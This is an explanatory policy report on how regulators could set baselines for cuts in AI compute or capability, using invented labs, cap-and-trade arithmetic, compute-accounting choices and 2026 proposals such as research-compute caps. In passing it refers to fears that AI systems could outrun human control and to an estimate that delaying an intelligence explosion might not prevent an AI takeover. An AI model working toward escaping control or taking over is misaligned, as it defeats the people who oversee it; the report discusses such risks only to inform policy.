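# Setting baselines for reductions in AI compute or capability

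## What a baseline does and which AI proposals need one

A baseline is the figure from which a regulator counts a reduction. A company ordered to cut its use of something by 30% has to know whether the cut is measured from last year's use, an average of several earlier years, or the use it had planned before the rule arrived. Governments have had to settle this for power-station emissions, refrigerants and fish catches. They would have to do so again if they limited the computing power that developers of artificial intelligence (AI) may use, or the speed at which AI systems may improve. Such limits are still only proposals, but there have been many more of them since the summer of 2026, and several depend on a baseline they don't specify.

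### Compute and capability

"Compute" means computing power. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* calls it an umbrella term, and its meaning varies with context. Developers use compute for training, which adjusts the numbers inside a model until the model performs well, and for inference, which is running a finished model, whether to answer customers or to do work inside the company. They also use it for research, since they try many small training runs before committing to a large one.

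The usual unit for a single training run is the FLOP, one floating-point operation (roughly one addition or multiplication). The largest runs take more than 10²⁶ FLOP. A company's total compute over a year is easier to count in chips and time. Companies own several kinds of AI chip, so analysts convert each kind into the number of Nvidia H100s (a widely used chip) with the same performance. One H100-equivalent-year is the work one H100 can do in a year. An H100 performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision common in training, or about 3 × 10²² a year, so a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 3,200 H100-equivalent-years at full speed and more in practice.

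Capability is what a model can do, and evaluators measure it with tests. One common measure is the length of the software tasks a model can complete, based on how long they take a human. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, uses this measure to describe recent progress. More compute generally produces a more capable model, though a better algorithm can produce an equally capable model with less compute.

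Most writers on AI limits start from compute because regulators can count it. Casper (2025), a paper on accounting rules for AI development, gives the usual reasons: compute correlates with capability and risk, regulators can measure it early in a model's life, and outsiders can verify it. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) adds that only a few companies have enough compute to matter. Compute is still only a proxy for danger, as advocates of using it mostly concede.

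### Why the starting figure can outweigh the percentage

Three invented companies make the arithmetic concrete. Their compute is in thousands of H100-equivalent-years.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab A | 100 | 200 | 260 (planned 400) |
| Lab B | 60 | 180 | 540 |
| Lab C | 0 | 0 | 90 |
| Total | 160 | 380 | 890 |

Lab A led early and planned to use 400 in 2026 but held back. Lab B has tripled its compute every year. Lab C opened in 2026.

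Suppose that at the end of 2026 a regulator orders each lab to cut by 30%. A lab's limit is (1 − r) × B, where r is the required cut and B is the baseline. If the baseline year is 2025, Lab B may use 0.7 × 180 = 126. If it is 2026, Lab B may use 0.7 × 540 = 378, three times as much. The 2025 baseline would require Lab B to cut its actual use of 540 by 77%.

Changing the percentage would not fix this. A 0% cut from a 2025 baseline leaves Lab B with 180, while a 60% cut from a 2026 baseline leaves it with 216. A "no reduction" rule can therefore be stricter than a "60% reduction" rule, and a reader who knows only the percentage cannot tell how strict the rule is.

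The real cut is larger than the nominal cut, r, because the lab has grown since its baseline. If G is the lab's present use divided by its baseline, the real cut is 1 − (1 − r)/G. In an industry that grows by 3% a year, a baseline one year old has G = 1.03, and a nominal cut of 30% becomes a real cut of 32%. Few people would object to that difference. Lab A's 2025 baseline has G = 1.3, which turns 30% into 46%, and Lab B's has G = 3.

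The choice of year also changes which labs benefit. A 2025 baseline limits Lab A to 140, Lab B to 126 and Lab C to zero, while a 2026 baseline raises those limits to 182, 378 and 63. If the regulator instead accepted Lab A's abandoned plan of 400 as its baseline, Lab A's limit would be 280. It uses 260, so it could expand and still meet a 30% cut. This kind of baseline relies on a business-as-usual path, an estimate of what a developer would have done without the rule. The developer is usually the best source for that estimate, but it also gains if the estimate is high.

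### What the baseline decides under each instrument

The simplest instrument is an obligation to reduce, under which each developer receives its own limit and cannot pay to exceed it. Once the regulator has fixed the percentage reduction, the limit depends only on the baseline. A 10% error in a lab's baseline therefore produces a 10% error in its limit, and no other developer can make up for it.

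Under cap-and-trade, by contrast, the regulator sets a total, gives out or sells allowances that each permit one unit of use, and lets the holders trade them. In *Condensed Version of Marketable Permit Report*, a review of such schemes in the United States, Schwartz describes the total as an absolute budget and illustrates the gain from trade with two polluters. One can cut a ton of greenhouse gas for $1, the other for $1,000. Cutting a ton each would cost $1,001, but the cost falls to $2 if the second polluter pays the first to cut both tons.

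A cap-and-trade system can use a baseline both to set the total cap and to divide it among labs. Suppose the cap is 623, which is 30% below the three labs' combined use in 2026, and the regulator gives allowances away in proportion to past use (known as grandfathering). If past use is measured in 2025, Lab A receives 328, Lab B 295 and Lab C none. Lab A needs only 260 to keep running at its 2026 level, so it can sell 68. If past use is measured in 2026, Lab A receives 182 and has to buy 78 to keep running at that level. The cap is 623 in both cases, but the choice of year shifts money between the labs, and the sums would be large if AI compute stays as valuable as it is now.

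Schwartz goes further and argues that firms make the same compliance decisions whether allowances are free or auctioned. He compares them to a ticket scalper, who charges the going price whether he bought the ticket or found it on the ground. On this view, an auction removes the need for individual baselines without weakening the cap. But the argument assumes a working market, and Schwartz reports that established holders have little reason to sell to new competitors. Rivals have accused large airlines of hoarding landing slots, for example. If two of three labs held every allowance, Lab C might find no seller.

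The baseline matters most in a baseline-and-credit system. A developer that stays below its baseline earns one tradable credit for each unit of difference, and no regulator fixes the total. Suppose Lab A uses 260 units of compute. With a baseline of 400, it earns 140 credits. With its 2025 use of 200 as the baseline, it earns none and is 60 over. If Lab B may buy Lab A's 140 credits and use 140 more units of compute in return, an overgenerous baseline directly increases total use. Schwartz notes that regulators sometimes join the two systems, so that sources outside a cap can sell verified credits to firms under it. An overgenerous baseline for one seller then loosens the cap for all of those firms.

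### Fixed thresholds need no history

Many AI rules already contain numerical thresholds, which are easily mistaken for baselines. One example in Casper is the threshold of 10²⁶ operations in the AI Diffusion Framework, a US export rule that has since been rescinded. Such a threshold applies to a model or training run based on its size alone, so a regulator can enforce it without knowing what the developer did last year. Lab C's first run is treated the same way as a run of equal size by Lab B.

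A threshold determines which runs a rule covers, but it doesn't limit the number of runs below it. At 40% of full speed, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 8,000 H100-equivalent-years, less than a tenth of what Lab C used in 2026. A developer can also split its work into pieces that each stay under the threshold. A threshold can therefore define which activity to limit, but a government that wants total compute use to fall, or to grow more slowly, still has to specify the starting level.

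### Proposals and bills in late 2026

The current debate dates largely from July 2026, when employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). One count put the signatories at 1,171, and IFP gives a figure above 1,300. They include Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They worry that companies are close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then run ahead of anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. Each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, so the signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". These tools would create the option to pace development, but the statement specifies no limit, unit or starting year, which is partly why so many people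 who disagree about policy could sign it.

Others have since tried to specify what pacing involves. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), a set of tentative proposals from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, defines it as moderating when AIs above a specified level of capability are created within a jurisdiction. IFP finds the word vague and proposes a conditional version, in which the government first specifies which kinds of automated research are dangerous and at what threshold, and encourages a shift of resources to safer uses only if a developer crosses that threshold.

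Two proposals would limit compute itself. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would cap the share of a company's compute that goes to capability research at 15% and have auditors verify how companies divide their compute. This cap doesn't need a historical baseline because it applies to whatever total the company has at the time. Christoph, in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, proposes tradable compute permits under a total cap and would require more permits from riskier developers. This scheme needs a baseline for setting the cap and, if the regulator gave permits away instead of auctioning them, a baseline for each developer as well. The academic paper *AI Cap-and-Trade* applies the same instrument to AI.

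In Congress, the proposal closest to needing a baseline is the draft SAFE AI Act, from the Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and the Republican Celeste Maloy. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that it would allow CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, to make companies specify and keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs". A bound on growth needs a baseline to which the permitted growth rate is applied. If CAISI allowed compute to grow by 50% a year from 2025, Lab B could use 405 in 2027, but if it counted from 2026, Lab B could use 810. The second limit would stay twice the first for as long as the rule lasted, because each year's limit is calculated from the previous year's.

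The other bills do not depend on past levels of compute or capability. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, and Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act centres on outside evaluation. Anthropic's draft bill relies on testing and size, as Baker Botts describe it in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). In the framework behind that bill, the rules apply only to developers of very large models whose annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose annual spending on AI research exceeds $1 billion. Amodei has separately called for a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build more advanced AI. The strictest of the bills, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act of Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders, would halt work on models above 10²⁵ operations until a new federal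 department had its staff and safety rules in place, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. A complete halt needs a threshold to define which work stops, but it does not need a baseline.

Hashim and colleagues mention neither credits nor tradable allowances in their account of the three evaluation bills, and no AI credit scheme appears to be operating anywhere as of early December 2026. It is also uncertain whether the US will adopt a binding limit. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November elections, with 56 Senate seats and at least 259 House seats according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). But President Donald Trump opposes binding rules, and overriding his veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives, as Wiblin notes in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from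 AI disaster*. Even if the SAFE AI Act passed, most of its measures would start only after 18 months, by which time Lab B's compute would have grown about fivefold if its past trend continued.

Talks between the United States and China have not addressed quantities. In September the two governments agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents and on a regular dialogue. Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough, according to the Straits Times article *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in the same newspaper's *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, thinks an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". For now, a baseline for AI would therefore most plausibly be domestic.

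### The case against any limit

The main objection to a limit is that it would sacrifice economic growth and hand the lead to a rival country. Trump, who holds this view, told Asia-Pacific leaders on the day of the Shenzhen meeting that AI was "unleashing extraordinary prosperity and growth" and that the United States would not allow anything to control or stifle it, according to ANI's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that he regards the industry as critical to global competition and an engine of the stock market. Some supporters of pacing accept part of the argument. Amodei rejects a full pause because he believes AI has great benefits and authoritarian states must not build it first, as Common Dreams reported in *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. IFP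 also warns that slower progress could delay cures for diseases.

IFP responds to concerns about growth by arguing that pacing can move resources instead of idling them. Chips that a company takes off automated research can serve customers, run new applications or support safety work, and the public might gain more from wider use of existing models than from faster development of new ones. IFP also expects that, without a prepared policy, public alarm after a serious incident would lead to something cruder, such as a ban on data centres. This is a reasonable defence of a cap on research, but a much weaker one of a limit on total compute, because Lab B's 30% cut would then come out of everything it does, including serving customers.

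On China, Lifland and colleagues reply that slower American progress would slow Chinese progress as well, since Chinese companies would have weaker models to learn from and less to steal. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is about six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow the United States closely. It concludes that restrictions on inputs would take away a sizable part of the American lead but probably not all of it, partly because each step up in capability takes a multiple of the compute of the step before, so even a large cut in compute loses less ground than one might expect. The 13-to-14-month figure deserves less confidence than the present gap because it describes a situation nobody has observed.

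How far the reply holds depends on the baseline. Lab B's compute triples every year, so the time it loses to a cut, in years, is ln(use ÷ limit) ÷ ln 3. A 30% cut from its 2026 compute gives a limit of 378 and sets it back about four months, while a 30% cut from its 2025 compute gives a limit of 126 and sets it back about sixteen. If capability depended only on compute and Chinese developers kept their pace, a lead of six or seven months would survive the first cut but not the second.

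## Choosing which compute to count

A regulator cannot use a baseline year until it has decided what to measure in it. The figures for Labs A, B and C were given, but a real company could report several different figures for one year, all of them accurate. For example, a company might have chips equivalent to 38,500 H100s. If it runs them for 80% of the year at 40% of their peak speed, it uses about 270 million H100-hours and performs about 4 × 10²⁶ operations. Any of these three figures can fall while another stays the same.

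### Chips, chip-hours or operations

Chips are the easiest to count from outside, because they leave sales records and fill large buildings. A chip count also includes capacity that a company keeps in reserve and could switch on once the rule is in force. Counting chips by legal ownership works badly because AI companies rent much of what they use, and the leased chips would go into the owner's baseline. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, cites the registration statement for Anthropic's stock market listing, in which the company warns that it may be left with leased or dedicated infrastructure that doesn't suit its needs. It makes more sense to count every chip a company has the right to run, and to count each chip once.

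Even then, the number of chips is a poor guide to how much work they do. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up sales, smuggling and domestic production and arrives at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. A companion article, *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis*, estimates from the workload that Chinese AI needs at least 560,000 H100-equivalents, and reaches 2.8 million only by assuming that 20% of the country's chips are running at a given moment. Its range for that share is 10 to 30%, which would put the stock between 1.9 and 5.6 million. A company with that much idle capacity could give up 60% of its chips, which would count as a 60% cut against a chip baseline, and still do as much work as before by running the rest half the time instead of a fifth of the time.

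Counting chip-hours closes this gap. The figures are also easy to obtain because, as Christoph points out, cloud providers already track usage to the GPU-hour (an hour's use of one AI chip). But chip-hours don't measure how many operations each chip performs. Engineers who raise a training run from 30% to 45% of peak speed get 50% more operations from the same chip-hours, and a company under a chip-hour limit has a strong incentive to make such improvements.

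A count of operations captures the gain, and legal thresholds for training runs already use one. But companies usually have to estimate it, either from the size of the model and its data or from chip-hours and an assumed fraction of peak speed. The count also depends on precision, the number of bits used in each calculation. An H100 performs about twice as many eight-bit as sixteen-bit operations a second, so a company that switches from sixteen-bit to eight-bit can roughly double its count without doing twice as much research. Operations are the better measure for single runs, but chip-hours look like the best compromise for a company's annual total, and the chip count can help check how many hours the company could have used.

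### Turning mixed chips into one unit

Anthropic uses Amazon's Trainium, Google's TPUs, and GPUs from Nvidia and AMD, but does not disclose the percentages, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). Epoch AI, a research group whose method ChinaTalk follows, compares chips by dividing each one's peak rate of eight-bit operations by the H100's. The first column below gives approximate figures for an H100, and the other two columns give figures for invented chips.

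| | H100 | Older chip | Newer chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak eight-bit operations (trillion a second) | 2,000 | 600 | 4,500 |
| H100-equivalents by operations | 1 | 0.3 | 2.25 |
| Memory bandwidth (terabytes a second) | 3.35 | 2 | 8 |
| H100-equivalents by memory bandwidth | 1 | 0.6 | 2.4 |

A company with 10,000 H100s, 20,000 older chips and 10,000 newer ones has 10,000 + (20,000 × 0.3) + (10,000 × 2.25) = 38,500 H100-equivalents.

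The table includes the lower half because peak operations measure only part of a chip's performance, as ChinaTalk concedes. Memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip moves data in and out of its memory, often limits inference. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) therefore compares chips by memory and communication between chips as well as operations.

The choice of ratio can determine whether a company's compute appears to have risen or fallen since the baseline year. Suppose a company had 100,000 of the older chips in its baseline year and has since replaced them with 20,000 of the newer ones. Its compute rose 50% if measured by operations, from 30,000 H100-equivalents to 45,000, but fell 20% if measured by memory bandwidth, from 60,000 to 48,000. A regulator would have to publish one table of ratios and apply it to the baseline year and every later year.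 Larsen and Dean would have companies print their conversion ratios in each disclosure, so that outsiders could at least see when the ratios changed.

### Training alone or every use

A regulator who counts only training covers the step that produces new models and leaves companies free to serve customers. According to the United Nations report, verifiers could check the split between training and inference today or in the near future. But much of the work behind a new model is inference. Developers run existing models to produce training material, called synthetic data. In reinforcement learning, where a model learns from scored attempts, making the attempts is also inference, and Larsen and Dean classify it that way. If the baseline covered only training, a company could move effort into these activities and report a reduction.

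European law deals with part of this problem by counting cumulatively. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk once its training has taken more than 10²⁵ operations. The preamble counts all computation meant to improve the model before release, including synthetic data generation and fine-tuning (further training of an existing model). Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes, as a rule of thumb, the provider of a new one if the modification takes more than a third of the original's training compute. If the original took 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the threshold is 10²⁵. Three affiliates could each add 30% of the original's compute, nearly doubling the total, without crossing that threshold, provided the regulator treated them as unrelated.

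A cumulative count of this kind still covers only one model. To set a baseline for a company, the regulator would also have to count the compute used in experiments that never led to a release.

If compute for every use counts, a company gains nothing by relabelling it. But the company could then meet its target by serving fewer customers while leaving its research untouched, because a chip that answers customers' questions counts the same as one that trains the next model. Gan infers from Anthropic's filing that the company already sells less inference than customers would buy, to keep compute for research.

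### One run, one company or one country

A limit on individual runs gives developers a reason to split them, which Christoph lists among the design problems his own scheme would face. Counting each model's cumulative compute prevents the simplest form of splitting, where a developer stops a run and restarts it under another name. It is less effective against a developer who trains several smaller models and uses their output to train a larger one.

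Once the regulator counts by company, a lab gains nothing by splitting runs, but it can still try to evade the count by renting chips abroad, passing work to an affiliate, or paying someone else for the results. Lifland and colleagues worry about this last route, since an outside firm could generate synthetic data or run the scored attempts, then send back only the graded material. They would have companies agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on customer data. Larsen and Dean count outside compute among the evasions that concern them most, and recommend that companies state explicitly that they don't use it this way. To withstand all these evasions, a company baseline would have to include every chip-hour that the company or an affiliate runs or pays for, in any country, and the compute used to produce any data it buys.

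Treaties and export rules work by country, but it can be unclear which country a chip should count towards. ChinaTalk counts chips inside China plus chips abroad that Chinese users can reach remotely, and names remote use and smuggling as the two main reasons its estimate is so uncertain. If an American-owned data centre in Malaysia rents its chips to a Chinese lab, the compute is Malaysian by location, American by ownership and Chinese by use. The chips may be left out of every country's baseline if each government picks the definition that suits it.

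ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* reports that John Moolenaar, who chairs the US House Select Committee on China, suggested a rolling limit that would hold China's total AI compute to 10% of American capacity. If American capacity doubled, China's limit would double too.

### Floors and caps on shares

The AI Futures Project has also based its compute proposals for American companies on shares. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues suggested that companies use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for transparent safety research, leaving at most 5% for developing more capable models. A temporary pause would be the extreme case, with companies required to use 100% of their compute for customers. Even then, a little progress would continue, since companies could generate data beforehand and store it, and human engineers would keep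 making inference more efficient.

The word "transparent" spares the regulator from having to define safety research. Lifland and colleagues expect most projects to mix safety with capability, and expect companies to know far more about the mixture than any regulator. They would therefore make companies publish the results and, with some exceptions, the code of all work done with this compute. A company that used it for capability research would pay the whole cost and share the benefit with its rivals. The floor would start at about 5%, low enough that it wouldn't matter if all of it went into capability research, and rise to 25% once the arrangement worked. The drawback is that researchers may keep their best production code out of projects they have to publish, and the safety work then becomes less relevant to real systems. (Another option in the same proposal, a nine-month lag on the models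 that companies may use for AI research, restricts capability instead of compute.)

In November Larsen and Dean replaced the floors with a single ceiling on capability research and described the accounting it would require. Each company would log every job on its chips, recording the chip type, hours, user and data involved. It would weight the hours by chip type, have AI and human reviewers sort the jobs into categories, and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. They give the following example.

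| Use of compute | Without pacing | With pacing |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Customer traffic the company also trains on | 2% | 1% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Capability research and development | 64% | 19% |
| Other research and development | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Customer traffic that feeds back into training counts as capability compute, so the capability share in this example falls from 66% to 20%. The proposed cap of 15% is stricter than the 20% in this example.

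The November proposal, unlike the August one, draws a line between safety and capability research. It counts work as capability research if it makes models more capable at all, even if it also makes them safer. The category includes experiments on algorithms, data generation and filtering, training, and any internal inference that supports these. Larsen and Dean admit that they have no crisp definition, but they think the wording matters less than making sure that nobody can advance capabilities much with compute from another category. Each disclosure would also describe a random sample of perhaps 30 projects from outside the capability category. This strict rule seems better for catching evasion, but it means that a safety project that happens to make the model more capable would fall under the same 15% cap as training runs.

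### How large the shares are now

Most public figures on current shares come from company accounts and are in dollars. Gan collects several estimates and derives bounds for Anthropic from its registration statement. Tom's Hardware uses the same filing to estimate how much of the total goes to free users of Claude, Anthropic's model.

| Company and period | Share of compute spending | What the share covers | Source |
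|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | about 75% | research and development | Gan |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about 50% | research and development | Gan |
| Anthropic, 2025 | about 60% | research and development | Gan |
| Anthropic, 2025 | at least 62% | everything except paying customers | Gan |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | at least 73% | everything except paying customers | Gan |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | at least 66% | training, research and internal use | Tom's Hardware |

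The 73% includes free users and staff who use Claude for ordinary work, so the share that goes to research is smaller, and some of that research is safety research. Dollars are also an imperfect measure of chip-hours, because a company can pay very different prices for the same hour of computing under old and new contracts.

Better figures may not exist yet, even inside the companies. Anthropic runs its compute as one pool and, as Gan quotes, plans it "on a total basis rather than by individual workload". Its estimate that safety took about 6% of research compute rests on best-effort labels for a single week of 2026. Christoph is right that compute is metered and billed, but this gives the total, and how the total divides among uses is still guesswork. A regulator who wanted a 2025 share as a baseline would have to reconstruct it from records kept for other purposes.

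By these rough figures, present practice is far from the August floors. Paying customers and free users together accounted for at most 34% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026, so a 70% floor would at least double their share. Safety research gets 6% of the research budget, which is about two-thirds of the total, so it gets about 4% of all compute, against a floor of 25%. Customers might well use the extra capacity, since Anthropic reports more demand than it can meet. But the same filing contains the warning about unsuitable infrastructure, and chips bought for training might sit idle if the company had to switch them to serving customers at short notice.

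The research share also affects whether a regulator should take compute for safety from customers or from capability research. Gan's model compares how much risk each transfer removes for a given loss of service. In the main case, where research has 50% of compute and customers can use everything that research later frees, taking from customers removes more risk for the same loss. Above a research share of about 64%, taking from research removes more, however much customers can use. The estimates in the table fall on both sides of 64%. The model's risk figures are assumptions borrowed from the AI Futures Project, so 64% is only a guide to where the answer might change. Even so, a regulator would need a more accurate research share than any now public to know which side a company was on.

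### What growth does to a share

A cap on research's share of a company's compute limits research only relative to the total, and the total is growing very fast. Suppose a company's compute starts at 100 and doubles every six months.

| Months from now | Total compute | Research at 60% | Research at 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 60 | 15 |
| 6 | 200 | 120 | 30 |
| 12 | 400 | 240 | 60 |
| 18 | 800 | 480 | 120 |
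| 24 | 1,600 | 960 | 240 |

After twelve months the capped company does as much research computing as it did before the cap, and then more. In general, it takes D × log₂(old share ÷ new share) to return to the old level, where D is the doubling time. A six-month doubling time is fast, but Anthropic's quarterly spending on compute grew at that rate in the year to mid-2026, from $1.39 billion to $5.56 billion. Gan, who uses the same rate, calls it a fast case and notes that spending is not physical compute. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, finds that the world's capacity has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022. At that rate, the company would return to its old level after 14 months. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown more slowly since 2024, at about 2.5 times a year according to You, in *New global AI computing capacity is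 doubling every 9 months*. If the whole stock came to grow at that rate, the return would take about 18 months.

This arithmetic helps in judging the main claim for the November cap. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would cause a one-year delay in the intelligence explosion, the rapid acceleration they expect once AI systems carry out AI research. The estimate assumes that the acceleration is coming soon, that less research compute would slow it, and that companies don't make up the loss with compute from outside the cap. They think a year's delay would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the time to put a stronger policy in place.

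Gan's model gives a separate way to see how a one-year delay might arise. In its main case, the speed of research rises with the square root of research compute, and the period of acceleration lasts 18 months at full speed. Under that formula, a cut from 66% to 15% causes a delay of about nine months if total compute doubles every six months, or about 20 months if total compute stops growing. A cut in share can never delay a milestone by more than the time total compute needs to grow by the same factor. Here the factor is 66 ÷ 15 = 4.4, which takes about 13 months with six-month doubling. A one-year estimate is therefore believable on this model, but it is close to the most that a 15% cap could achieve at that growth rate.

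The timing of the delay also matters. Lifland and colleagues observe that a constant share adds most of its extra time at fairly low levels of capability. They would prefer to have that time later, when systems are more dangerous and more useful for safety research. Their modelling of the August floors starts the restriction only once AI can fully automate software engineering. It also assumes that published safety research helps capability research as much as another 5% of compute would, which doubles the 5% that the floors leave.

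A company can also arrange for its total to grow. Under a 15% cap, every 85 units of compute it adds for other purposes let it add 15 for research. If idle chips count towards the total, as they do in Larsen and Dean's illustration, new racks raise the research allowance before they serve any customers. A merger can raise the allowance too. Lab C, with 90 units all in research, would be far over a 15% cap on its own. If it joined a cloud company that had 600 units and did no AI research, the group's cap would be 15% of 690, or about 104, and Lab C could continue its research unchanged.

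An absolute limit has none of these weaknesses. A limit set at 15% of Lab B's total compute in 2026 would allow it 81 units of research compute that year and every year after. A limit of 15% of each year's total would instead allow 243 units in 2027 and 729 in 2028 if the lab's compute kept tripling. But an absolute limit requires reliable figures for a past year, and it locks in the companies' ranking from that year. A share avoids both problems. It also keeps research compute at a quarter of what it would otherwise be (15% instead of 60%), however fast the industry grows, without anyone having to forecast that growth. A share may be enough for a government that wants to gain a year, but keeping research compute below today's level requires an absolute limit, either alone or alongside the share.

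### Permits weighted by risk

Christoph's proposal for tradable permits keeps an absolute cap but weights compute by risk. The cap would cover only training runs that a regulator judges to be high-stakes, based on compute thresholds and other signs of capability. Independent evaluations would determine how many permits a developer needs per unit of compute, with fewer required for strong safeguards and a low risk of misuse, and more for weak safeguards. A developer could then save money by investing in safety, much as a bank needs less capital if it holds safer assets.

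Lower multipliers can cancel a cut in total compute. Suppose the regulator issues 623 permits, 30% below the 890 units that Labs A, B and C used in 2026, and, for simplicity, that the scheme covers all of that compute. If every lab has a multiplier of 1, the labs must cut their compute by 30%. If all three then improve their safeguards and qualify for a multiplier of 0.7, the 623 permits cover 623 ÷ 0.7 = 890 units, and the labs can return to their 2026 level.

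Whether that is a failure depends on what the cap is for. If it is meant to reduce risk and the multiplier measures risk accurately, the scheme has worked, because total risk has fallen by 30%. If it is meant to slow the growth of capabilities, the cut has disappeared. A regulator who relies on evaluations to set the multiplier may not know whether risk has fallen or the cut has simply been lost. Companies would also gain as much from a lenient evaluator as from a better safeguard.

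The baseline would have to use the same unit as the limit. Otherwise, a lab with a multiplier of 0.7 could compare its weighted use this year with its unweighted use in 2026 and claim a 30% reduction without changing anything. A regulator could rescale the multipliers each year so that their average, weighted by compute, stayed at 1. That would hold physical compute to the cap, but the number of permits a lab needed would depend partly on how its competitors had scored.

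## Measuring capability and allowing for better algorithms

A fixed limit on compute becomes less restrictive over time, even if every company obeys it. Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations, so the same chip-hours achieve more each year. Analysts account for this with effective compute, which is compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a stated date. If efficiency grows by a factor of e each year, a company under a fixed limit has eᵗ times as much effective compute after t years.

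Lab B's limit under a 30% cut from its 2025 baseline was 126 units. At e = 3, those 126 units are equivalent to 378 after one year and 1,134 after two, which is more than twice the 540 that Lab B used in 2026. To keep effective compute at its starting level, the regulator would have to divide the limit by three every year, reducing it to 1/27 of the original after three years.

### How fast efficiency improves

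Estimates of e differ widely, partly because they measure different things. The figure of about 3 comes from Epoch AI, which used more than 200 test results for language models from 2012 to 2023 to estimate how much compute a model needed to predict text with a given accuracy. That amount fell by a factor of 2.8 a year, halving about every eight months. But text prediction is a narrow test, and the data end before developers began training models to reason at length.

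One estimate, based on broader evidence, is a factor of about 6 a year. It comes from placing models on one scale built from many benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) and comparing the compute that earlier and later models needed to reach the same point. The range runs from 1 to 50, which gives a regulator very little guidance. At 1, algorithms don't improve and a fixed compute limit keeps capability at the same level, while at 50 the limit would have to fall to 1/125,000 of its original value in three years to do so.

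The highest estimates, 16 to 60, describe catch-up progress, which tracks the smallest amount of compute with which a later model matches a capability that some model already has. Latecomers can copy known methods and train on the output of stronger models, so they save more compute than the pioneers did. These figures are also relevant to leading companies, because a leader that a rule pushes back to an earlier year's compute must likewise use less compute to reproduce what its last model could do.

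| Yearly gain in efficiency (e) | Limit after one year | Limit after three years | Time until gains cancel a 30% cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 33% | 1/27 | 3.9 months |
| 6 | 17% | 1/216 | 2.4 months |
| 16 | 6% | 1/4,096 | 1.5 months |
| 60 | 2% | 1/216,000 | 1 month |

The two middle columns give the limit that would hold effective compute constant. If a regulator tightens the limit assuming that e is 3 but it is actually 6, companies have 2³ = 8 times the intended effective compute after three years. If the regulator assumes 6 and e is actually 3, they have an eighth of the intended amount.

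The rate may not stay constant either. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said in November 2026 that the company's progress in pretraining (the first and largest stage of training, on text and code) had sped up sharply during the year. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, he attributes this mainly to long-term investment in research and compute and only partly to automation, but he thinks AI-driven research could bring many fundamental improvements in quick succession as soon as 2027.

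A limit on research compute would also slow the search for better algorithms, because developers find them by running experiments. If the rate of progress in efficiency is proportional to the square root of research compute, as the speed of capability research is in Gan's modelling, a company with a quarter of its research compute would progress half as fast. An efficiency gain of a factor of 3 a year would then fall to √3, or about 1.7. An estimate of algorithmic progress based on unrestricted years is therefore probably too high for the years under the rule.

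Even with a reliable rate, dividing a company's whole limit by it each year would be hard to justify. At e = 3, Lab B's more generous limit of 378, from the 2026 baseline, would fall to 14 in three years, and Lab B uses the same chips to serve its customers. A falling limit is more workable if it covers only research compute. A government that wants to slow growth rather than stop it can multiply the limit by g ÷ e each year, which lets effective compute grow by a chosen factor g. With g = 2 and e = 3, the limit falls by a third each year and reaches 30% of its starting level after three years.

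### Two scales of capability

A baseline in capability avoids this conversion, since a better algorithm raises the score directly. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, also favor capability because they consider it a better proxy for risk than training compute and easier to evaluate than risk itself. They would use compute as a first filter and capability as the main trigger for extra safety measures. However, their argument concerns thresholds, which only have to separate models above a line from those below it. A percentage reduction also needs a scale on which percentages are meaningful.

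The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks. Epoch assumes that a model's expected score on a benchmark is

1 ÷ (1 + exp(−a × (C − D))),

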